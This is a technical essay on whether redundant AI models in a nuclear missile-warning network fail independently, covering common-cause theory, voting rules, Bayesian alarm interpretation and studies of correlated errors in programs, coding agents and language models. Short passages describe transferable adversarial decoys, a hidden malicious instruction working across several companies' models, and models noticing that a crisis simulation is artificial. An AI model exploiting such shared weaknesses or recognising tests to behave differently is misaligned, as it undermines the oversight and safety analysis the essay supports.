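The dependency map helps identify what β has to cover. In the invented warning cell, the map already includes the update channel and the data centre as separate failures. If the designer adds a second fusion model there, β should include only the shared causes that the map leaves out, such as training on the same launch simulator. Otherwise the calculation counts the same failure twice.

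### Inputs of unequal difficulty

Two teams could share no supplier, data or computers and still produce models that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) expressed this idea mathematically in the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

They start from all the programs that different programmers might write for the same task. The *difficulty* of an input, θ, is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Now pick two programs at random, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. On an input of difficulty θ, each fails with probability θ, and both fail with probability θ². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the designer has to average θ² over all the inputs the system may receive. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average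 plus its variance, a measure of how widely the quantity varies. Therefore:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the result if the programs failed independently. Because the variance cannot be negative, two separately developed programs can never do better than this on average, and they match it only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 98% of missiles follow ordinary flight paths, on which no model fails, while 2% fly unusually low and half of all models miss any given one. The mean difficulty is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so a typical model has a miss rate of 1%. Two models built by separate teams would both miss 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 of the missiles, or 0.5%. This is fifty times the rate under independence, and adding the second model only halves the number of failures. When the first model misses a missile, the missile must be one of the low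 ones, so the second model has an even chance of missing it too. An engineer who observed this pair without knowing about low flight paths would estimate β at about 0.5, even though the teams had shared nothing.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a similar invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. One randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair fail together 0.37% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail together only about 0.003% of the time. The second program therefore prevents only about a third of the failures.

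A low failure rate therefore does not make failures independent. If every kind of missile were equally hard to detect and half of all models missed each one, the models would be useless, but their failures would be independent. The failures of very accurate models would be strongly dependent if they all involved the same rare flight path. As developers fix the easy mistakes, hard inputs may account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

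Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much variation in the difficulty of inputs can matter in systems that take a majority vote. They had no measurements of difficulty, so they invented a distribution in which programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. Bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen under this distribution.

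The formula describes the average over all the pairs that teams might have produced, and a particular pair may be much better or worse. Designers can seldom measure one of its terms, because estimating the difficulty of an input would require many separately developed programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that designers have to measure the dependence between two versions and cannot assume that the versions are independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written programs also ruled out independence.

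Eckhardt and Lee also assume that the two developments do not influence each other. If both developers train their AI models on the same simulator, the pair may do worse than the formula predicts.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Developers can try to counter this by deliberately using different methods, for example different sensors, training data or kinds of model. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to such cases. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes:

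P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B as well. It is negative if they tend to be easier than usual for B, and the pair then fails less often than two independent systems would.

Suppose 2% of missiles fly low and another 2% appear against a cluttered background. Method A misses half of the low ones and no others, and method B misses half of the cluttered ones and no others. Each method misses 1% of all missiles, but they never miss the same one, so at least one of them always detects the missile. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same missile 0.01% of the time.

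A small change in miss rates can remove this advantage. If A misses 49% of the low missiles and 1% of the cluttered ones, and B does the reverse, each still misses 1% overall and their weaknesses still look almost perfectly complementary. But both systems now miss the same missile 0.02% of the time, twice the rate under independence. To do better than independence in this example, each method would have to miss fewer than about 0.5% of the missiles that are hard for the other.

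Even so, the pair is far better than two models developed by method A, which would both miss about 0.48%. The theory's practical value lies in this comparison. If two methods are equally reliable on average and only one model in a pair has to work, a pair developed by both methods can be expected to do at least as well as a pair developed by one. Littlewood and colleagues say the practical usefulness of negative covariance "remains moot", and they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

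The condition that the methods are equally reliable matters. Suppose that A misses only low missiles, and half of those, while B misses 60% of the low ones and 90% of the cluttered ones. Most of B's failures occur where A has none, yet A and B together miss 0.6% of all missiles, whereas two models made by method A miss 0.5%. A designer who chose B only because it differs from A would have made the network worse. However, two methods that are each somewhat worse than A may make the best pair if their weaknesses differ enough.

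### Voting rules and the two kinds of error

So far the network has raised an alarm if either model reported a missile. This rule makes missed warnings rarer but false alarms more common. If each model wrongly reports an attack in 1% of harmless cases and the errors are independent, neither does so in 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of those cases. The network raises a false alarm in the other 1.99%, nearly twice as often as one model would.

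The designer can instead require both models to agree, as the invented warning cell does with its sensors, but either model can then block a genuine warning by missing it. With three models, the network can follow the majority. The table gives the results when each model has a 1% rate of each kind of error. The columns for β = 0.1 show the results if a tenth of the errors of each kind have a cause that affects every model.

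| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms if independent | Missed warnings if independent | False alarms if β = 0.1 | Missed warnings if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Each rule for two models reduces one kind of error but nearly doubles the other. Correlation between the models' errors weakens both effects, and if the models always made the same errors, every row would match the first. So a claim that a second model "improves reliability" has no clear meaning until the designer specifies the voting rule and the kind of error.

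The right choice depends on weighing the harm from each kind of error. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell build their model of warning decisions around this trade-off and allow the signals to be correlated. In nuclear warning, the harm also depends on how leaders plan to respond. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, therefore treat the choice of a response policy as depending partly on how reliable the warning is. A state that plans to launch before enemy warheads arrive is more exposed to false alarms than one prepared to absorb the attack first.

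Nuclear planners face the same choice with sensors. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses "launch on warning" for a policy in which indications from either satellites or radar are enough for leaders to consider launching, and "launch under attack" for one that requires both. Requiring both rules out more false alarms, but collecting the extra evidence leaves less time for a decision. The model assumes that the United States and Russia require both in calm periods and only one in a crisis, though the paper acknowledges that the real practice is uncertain.

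A majority vote of three systems reduces both kinds of error, but with β = 0.1 the improvement is about eightfold, compared with more than thirtyfold if the systems failed independently. A majority vote also gives no protection on inputs that most models get wrong. If 60% of possible models misread a new type of decoy, the chance of misreading it is 60% for one model chosen at random, 65% for a majority of three separately developed models, and 68% for a majority of five. Eckhardt and Lee show that if such inputs are common enough, adding more versions can make the whole system fail more often.

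Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different methods does not always improve a majority vote. Suppose that 0.5% of missiles fly low, another 0.5% appear against cluttered backgrounds, and another 0.5% have unfamiliar rocket motors. Model A misses the low and the cluttered ones, B the cluttered and the unfamiliar ones, and C the low and the unfamiliar ones. Each model misses only 1% of missiles, but two of the three models miss each difficult type. The majority vote therefore misses 1.5% of missiles, while three copies of any one model would miss 1%.

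The effect on the whole function can also be much smaller than the effect on one component. Take the invented warning cell again, and suppose that its sensors and fusion model each have a 1% rate of both errors. The converter, language model, update channel and data centre each cause a false alarm, or suppress a warning, 0.1% of the time. Because these probabilities are small, the designer can approximate the total by adding up the minimal cut sets:

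- False alarms: 1% from the fusion model, 0.4% from the other four components and 0.01% from the two sensors failing together, or about 1.4%.
- Missed warnings: 2% from the two sensors, 1% from the fusion model and 0.4% from the other four components, or about 3.4%.

Now the designer adds a second fusion model with β = 0.1 and requires both to agree. The fusion step's false alarm rate falls ninefold, from 1% to 0.11%. The cell's total false alarm rate falls only to about 0.5%, because the other four components are still single points of failure. Missed warnings rise to about 4.3%. A contractor could truthfully advertise the ninefold improvement, even though the officer using the cell would see false alarms fall less than threefold and somewhat more missed attacks.

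### Rare attacks and repeated alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the model raises an alarm in 1% of the cases where there is no attack. An officer looking at an alarm needs to know the reverse, the probability of an attack given the alarm. This also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. *Bayes' rule* connects the two:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

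Suppose that on 100 million occasions a model must judge whether an attack is under way, and that there is an attack on 100 of them, or one in a million. The model detects 99 of the 100 attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other occasions, or about a million times. Only 99 of its roughly one million alarms are real. The probability that any one alarm means an attack is therefore about one in 10,000, even though the model is right 99% of the time both when there is an attack and when there is not.

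History is consistent with this pattern. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) records six false alarms at NORAD in 1978, 1979 and 1980. There was no attack in those years, so any alarm was bound to be false. The same is true at any warning centre in peacetime, and an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right every time so far.

A second model that agrees with the first should raise the officer's confidence. How much depends on how often both would raise an alarm if there were no attack. With independent models this happens 0.01% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it happens 0.11% of the time. Starting from the same chance of one in a million, and using the error rates from the voting table, Bayes' rule gives:

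| Models that report an attack | Probability of an attack if independent | Probability of an attack if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.97% | 0.09% |
| All of three | 49% | 0.10% |

In the independent case, three matching reports raise the probability of an attack from very low to about 50 percent. In the correlated case, the second report raises the probability ninefold and the third adds almost nothing. Once the reports agree, the most likely explanation is a shared cause affecting all the models, which another model exposed to the same cause cannot rule out.

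The starting probability of an attack matters at least as much as the number of models. In a severe crisis, officers might put that probability at 1% before any sensor reports an attack. A single alarm would then raise it to 50%, and two correlated alarms would raise it to about 90%. In peacetime, the same two alarms from the same models meant a one-in-1,100 chance of an attack.

Nobody knows the right starting probability. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, note that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy". A designer should therefore repeat the calculation over a wide range of starting values rather than show an officer one precise percentage that depends mostly on a guess.

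The starting figure can also hide dependence, because officers base it partly on intelligence reports. If the same language model is used to produce those reports and interpret the sensor data, one error can both raise the expectation of an attack and appear to confirm it. The calculation would then count the effects of that error as separate evidence.

Agreement among many systems can reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses witnesses who try to identify a suspect in a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In 1% of cases the line-up is biased, and every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability that he is guilty peaks at about 94%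 with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree. Witnesses in a fair line-up would sometimes disagree, so a long run of identical answers suggests that the line-up was biased.

The effect can appear even when the shared failure is much rarer. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. In the warning example, a fourth matching report would lower the probability of an attack, because four working models are slightly less likely than three to all detect a real attack. The drop is tiny because these models are much more reliable than the witnesses. It would be larger for models that often disagree about real but ambiguous events.

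Gunn and colleagues mention an ancient Jewish legal rule that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge found him guilty. A warning centre should not treat every unanimous alarm as false, since a real attack should also produce agreement. But if five tools that usually give different results for faint tracks all report the same faint missile, the officer should check the feed and software they share before running a sixth. A radar return that never passed through the shared converter would be more useful than another analysis of the converted data.

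## Whether different AI models fail independently

To calculate what a second model adds, a designer needs to know how often it fails on inputs where the first one fails. Public data on this are scarce for missile warning, but researchers have measured shared failures in ordinary programs, AI-written code, exam answers and forecasts. In each case, failures coincided more often than they would if they were independent, though how much more often varied widely.

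### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the late 1970s, the computer scientists Chen and Avizienis proposed having separate teams write the same program and having the finished programs vote on each result. This method, called N-version programming, should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

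Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and in Irvine, California, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether a group of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each program was given a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared.

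The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests, and counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected value, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

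Some pairs were much more alike than this average suggests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one program from Irvine failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. These shared faults were mostly subtle mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer also overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. These mistakes fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

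Majority voting still reduced the failure rate roughly seventeenfold. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three failed on about 0.004%. If the programs had failed fully independently at the same individual rates, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) rejected the result, arguing that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they understood it. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with explicit diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams. In his view, the 1986 results reflected only a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which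 they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted the wrong thing, because a vote fails when several programs give wrong results on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused coincident failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether its programs failed independently. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to write different programs.

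The reply gives one side of the dispute, but it cites a result that is difficult to dismiss. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, came to the same conclusion about independence. The team collected 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to UCLA's. Majority voting among groups of three programs reduced the average failure rate about thirtyfold, from 0.6% to 0.02%.

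The critics may still be right that a stricter process produces fewer shared faults. Showing this would take a controlled comparison of two processes on the same task, and Knight and Leveson knew of none. They objected to calculating a system's reliability as if its parts failed independently, particularly when lives depend on the system. Their experiment used students and short programs, the longest about 1,000 lines, and they did not claim that the result would hold for every application or that N-version programming was useless.

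### AI agents repeat the experiment

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same anti-missile specification to AI coding agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them write, run and correct programs. They used five agent systems with 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

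On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Changing the company or the programming language often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

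Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one, so the program can wrongly report that the points do not fit.

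Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in total, and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, whereas the worst single program had failed 10,469 times. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program but could not help when two of the three programs shared the common mistake.

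The researchers regard this as strong evidence in favour of N-version programming with agents. However, their data also show that choosing the best developer would have worked better than forming groups at random, since none of the 11 admitted programs written by OpenAI's Codex agent ever failed. But a designer would not know in advance which developer was best, and all 48 programs had passed the same entry tests. The experiment covers only one specification and one program for each combination of agent, model and language. That specification has also been public for decades, so discussions of it may have been in the models' training data.

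Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks but less advanced models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded solutions that failed basic tests. On average, 66% of the pairs of remaining solutions to a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. For tests at the limits of the permitted input, such as the largest allowed values, the figure was 72%.

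The researchers also measured how much of the possible gain from independent failures majority voting achieved. Suppose single programs solve 88% of problems, and groups of three would solve 98% if their failures were independent. If the groups actually solve 93%, voting has achieved half of the possible gain. In the study, groups of three achieved 43% of the gain and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, those figures fell to 27% for groups of three and 24% for groups of five. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution barely changed which tests it failed, so prompting one model in several ways is a poor substitute for using several models.

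The exact percentages apply only to problems of medium difficulty, because Nogueira and colleagues removed those that nearly all models solved or failed. They also calculated the chance rate as if every test in a category were equally hard. Some of the excess over chance may therefore come from hard tests rather than from any special similarity between the models, but the vote fails just as often either way.

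These findings also matter for conventional software in a warning network. In the invented warning cell, a single converter program could falsify both sensor feeds. A designer might order a second converter from another contractor, but if both contractors use coding agents to write the program, the two converters may contain the same mistake.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions can show whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, which pass-or-fail tests cannot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this using results from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted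 how often the two had chosen the same option.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if they chose a wrong option at random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if the same company made both | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
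| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The random figures differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Those characteristics explained only 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so a designer cannot reliably predict how alike two models are from their companies and accuracy.

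In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions across 1,800 combinations. The researchers rated 450 of these by hand and measured how each model's ratings deviated from the human ones. These deviations were strongly correlated between models, at about 0.65 for a typical pair. Coming from the same company had no clear effect on the correlation, but more accurate models were again more correlated. The ratings are subjective, so a deviation from the human rating is not necessarily an error.

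A designer should treat an undisclosed base model as shared, as one pair of models on HELM illustrates. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. This agreement does not prove a common origin, but nobody should use such a pair as two independent opinions.

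The 60% figure measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong, not how often they fail together. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, they might both be wrong on 1% of all questions, as independence predicts, or on 8%. In either case they could choose the same wrong option in 60% of their shared failures, but the pair with 8% overlap would be a far worse safeguard. The figure is therefore not an estimate of β, the share of failures with a common cause.

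Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong is useless for classifiers that can only answer "missile" or "debris". There is only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree. The measure is more informative for language models that summarise intelligence, because their errors can take many forms. If two chatbots misread a cargo manifest in different ways, the disagreement would alert an analyst to the problem, but if both invented the same nuclear component, they would seem to confirm each other.

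Kim and colleagues also examined what happens when one model grades another's answers. The grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the grading model. A network that uses a second model to review the first model's reports has the same weakness.

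In a simulated job market, using many models did not make employers' rejections independent. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so rejecting them was not an error.

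### Are better models more alike?

If accuracy makes errors more alike, the benefit of a second model could shrink as the technology improves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure corrected for the models' accuracy, counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and used the probability that each model assigned to every option. Their preliminary analysis of the causes indicated that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, strengthens the trend.

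Part of the trend may come from the exams. An accurate model's few errors are mostly on hard questions, which often have one tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key have the same effect, because two good models that both give the correct answer appear to have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others.

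In the programming study, Nogueira and colleagues found partly the opposite: the failures of stronger models resembled those of other models less than the failures of weaker models did. The least similar pair was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the study tested only twelve models, and it measured whether programs failed the same tests, while the exam studies measured whether models chose the same wrong answer, so both findings could be true. A designer should not assume that the next generation of models will be more independent, or less.

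A more recent study looked for a way to identify dissimilar pairs without knowing how their makers built them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program. Such a program shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two texts x and y have patterns in common, joining them lets the program save extra space. With C for the compressed length, the distance between the texts is:

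Distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose one text compresses to 1,000 bytes and another to 1,200. If they have nothing in common, the joined text takes 2,200 bytes and the distance between them is 1. If the joined text takes only 1,500, the distance is about 0.42. Two texts may also seem similar because they use the same letters equally often, so the researchers scrambled the order of the bytes, measured the distance again and removed the part of the similarity that letter frequencies could explain.

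The researchers then gave the same models ten benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and general knowledge, with five attempts at each question. Pairs of models whose writing differed more by the compression measure tended to share fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, although on six it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

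This relationship is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation left after the controls. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means the maximum possible, shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among the least similar. Even the least similar pairs remained above chance on average. The measure could help a designer decide which pairs to test first, but it cannot replace a test on the task itself. The study included models as recent as GPT-5.6, so the problem extends beyond the older models on the leaderboards.

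### Forecasts of real events

Intelligence analysts often have to judge what will happen, a skill that exam questions test poorly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro already knew the outcomes. If a model gave an event a 70% chance, its error was +0.7 if the event did not happen and −0.3 if it did.

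The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For errors of equal size, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise". All three also overestimated the chance that the event would happen.

The correlation probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because all three forecast the same events, some of which no one could predict. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither was biased. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from other research and may not be directly comparable. Some outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. Removing the 27% of questions on which this seemed likely left the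 correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

In the same study, human forecasters on Metaculus tended, before ChatGPT appeared, to err in the same subject areas as the models later did. Spiro suggests that the models inherited these biases from human writing. The pattern rests on only five subject areas and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this explanation is a hypothesis at most. If it is right, human review may be a weaker safeguard, because an analyst may find a model's mistakes plausible for the same reason that the model made them. The human forecasts were still much more accurate overall, so the people were not redundant despite having similar biases.

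### Examples missing from the training data

None of these studies isolates the effect of shared training data, because companies rarely disclose what they used. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) isolates it in theory. The paper examines whether a developer with one dataset can produce several models that seldom all fail on the same case, and finds that the answer depends on why a single model fails.

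Different models may fail on the same case because their shared training data contain no examples of it. Suppose that one in 1,000 missile launches uses an unusual rocket motor, and that developers train their models on the same 1,000 randomly chosen launches. The probability that the motor is missing from the data is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, nothing in the data distinguishes launches that use it from events that are not missile launches, so every model trained on the data may reject them, whether developers train one model or ten.

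More data would reduce the chance of a joint failure. With 5,000 launches, the chance that the motor is missing from the data falls to 0.7%. Five developers who each had their own random 1,000 launches would have the same 0.7% chance that none of them had seen the motor, so the benefit comes from the additional launches. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, whatever the training method.

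The other possible cause is chance within the training process. Developers usually start training from random numbers, and two runs on the same data can produce different models. If 40% of runs misclassify a certain decoy, five separate runs will all misclassify it only about 1% of the time, so in this case training several models on the same data is worthwhile. The paper shows that this works for methods whose results depend mainly on the random starting numbers and hardly at all on which sample of data the developer drew.

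Cohen and colleagues did not test deployed models. The theory uses yes-or-no classification and assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later meet. That assumption is too optimistic for missile warning. A new enemy missile that has never flown in a test appears in none of the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind will not add it. A classifier might still recognise the missile from its resemblance to others, but if it does not, a second classifier trained on the same recordings gives little protection. Data from a different origin, such as a simulator whose developers made different assumptions, would give better protection.

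### Attacks and simulated crises

These measurements all concern accidental errors. An adversary can do more damage by searching for inputs that make several models fail. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools classifiers trained by other developers, because the models rely on similar features. Security researchers call this a transferable attack. An adversary who cannot obtain the warning model can therefore train a substitute and design a decoy that defeats it, in the hope that the decoy also defeats the real model.

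Attacks often transfer imperfectly between models, so a second model can still help. But a low rate of shared errors in ordinary tests is a poor guide to how many attacks will transfer. Two models may make the same error on only one in 10,000 ordinary tracks, but an adversary who learns what that track looks like can reproduce it at will. The adversary can also train several substitute models and keep only the decoys that fool all of them. With language models, one malicious instruction hidden in a document may work on products from several companies.

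Language models may also share tendencies that cannot be measured as errors. Researchers can study these in simulated crises, where models play the governments of rival states and choose among actions such as negotiating, mobilising forces or using nuclear weapons. If models from several companies all escalated in the same situations, asking a second model for advice would add little, because both would tend to favour the same options.

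The results of such simulations are hard to interpret because there are no correct answers to compare them against. When every model escalates, the cause may be a tendency they share or a scenario that offers few other sensible choices. The wording of the instructions and the list of permitted actions can also affect the outcome. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the scenario and the wording, and give the same material to experienced officials. Even then, the officials would know or suspect that no real city was at risk, and the models may also detect that the scenario is simulated. A simulation can show that two models recommend the same course of action, which is useful to know before a planner uses both to draft options, but it provides no evidence about whether two radar classifiers would miss the same missile.

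### From exam questions to missile warning

The exam studies are most relevant to the parts of a nuclear-relevant network that use language models, such as tools that summarise intelligence or draft plans. Even for these tools, the exam figures do not apply, because an analyst's question usually has no list of options and the answer may depend on classified documents that only some of the tools can read. Two tools that retrieve the same faulty document could agree more often than their underlying models do in an exam.

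A classifier that processes radar or infrared data may have little in common with a chatbot. It is likely to be smaller and trained on much narrower data. Two such classifiers could be more independent of each other than two language models, because language models are trained on much of the same internet text. They could also be less independent, because so few recordings of missile launches exist that the classifiers' developers may have had to use the same ones. Exam results cannot show which is true.

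Rare failures are also much harder to study than exam errors. Models get thousands of leaderboard questions wrong, so researchers have plenty of joint failures to count. Suppose two warning models each fail once in 1,000 inputs. If they fail independently, a test with 10,000 inputs will almost certainly contain no joint failures. If they fail together 100 times more often than independence predicts, the expected number is still only one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. A designer who sees no joint failures therefore learns very little about whether the models fail independently. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak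 to substitute for experimental evidence.

Designers can learn more by testing the kinds of input that are likely to cause failures, such as faint tracks, unusual flight paths and sensor faults. If both models fail on 30 of 100 simulated low trajectories, the designers have found a shared weakness, though the test does not measure how often an enemy would use such a trajectory. The test can also miss a weakness if the simulator leaves out the same effects as the training data.

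Until such tests exist for a particular pair of models, the designer has to calculate with a range of assumptions. One should be that the second model fails on nearly every input the first fails on, since some pairs of student programs, of coding agents and of commercial language models behaved this way. If the network is acceptable only when the models are close to independent, the designer should not rely on the second model to make it safe.

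## What missile warning has learned about redundancy

Designers of missile warning networks had to deal with shared failures long before anyone proposed using AI in them. The United States adopted dual phenomenology, which requires both satellites and radars to confirm an attack. Three serious false alarms between 1979 and 1983 tested this approach and the people who applied it. In the two American cases, the sensors worked correctly, and the false data came from the computers and communication equipment behind them.

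### Infrared satellites and ground radars

An infrared satellite has to detect a ballistic missile during the first few minutes of flight, while its motor is burning. A ground radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes, so it can track a missile or warhead long after the motor has stopped and confirm that a solid object is moving along a missile's path. However, it cannot detect anything below its horizon, which hides a distant missile early in its flight.

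*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the American network at the time. The two senators had investigated that year's false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

| Sensor | What it detects | When it detects it | Who receives its data directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Burning motors of both land-based and submarine-launched missiles | Shortly after launch | All four command posts |
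| Pave Paws radars | Missiles from submarines off the east and west coasts | Within minutes of launch | All four command posts |
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars | Intercontinental missiles | Several minutes later | NORAD only |
| PARCS, a radar in North Dakota | Intercontinental missiles | Last phase of flight | NORAD only |

The four command posts were NORAD, the Pentagon's command center, its alternate in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD also analysed the data from every sensor and sent its results to the other three. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays for a submarine attack, one computed from the sensor data and one showing NORAD's results.

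Satellites and radars give false alarms for different reasons. The satellites compared each heat source with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Radars have given false alarms for solid objects that had no burning motor for a satellite to detect. In 1960 a radar in Greenland indicated an attack after receiving echoes from the moon, and in October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo indicated a launch when it detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

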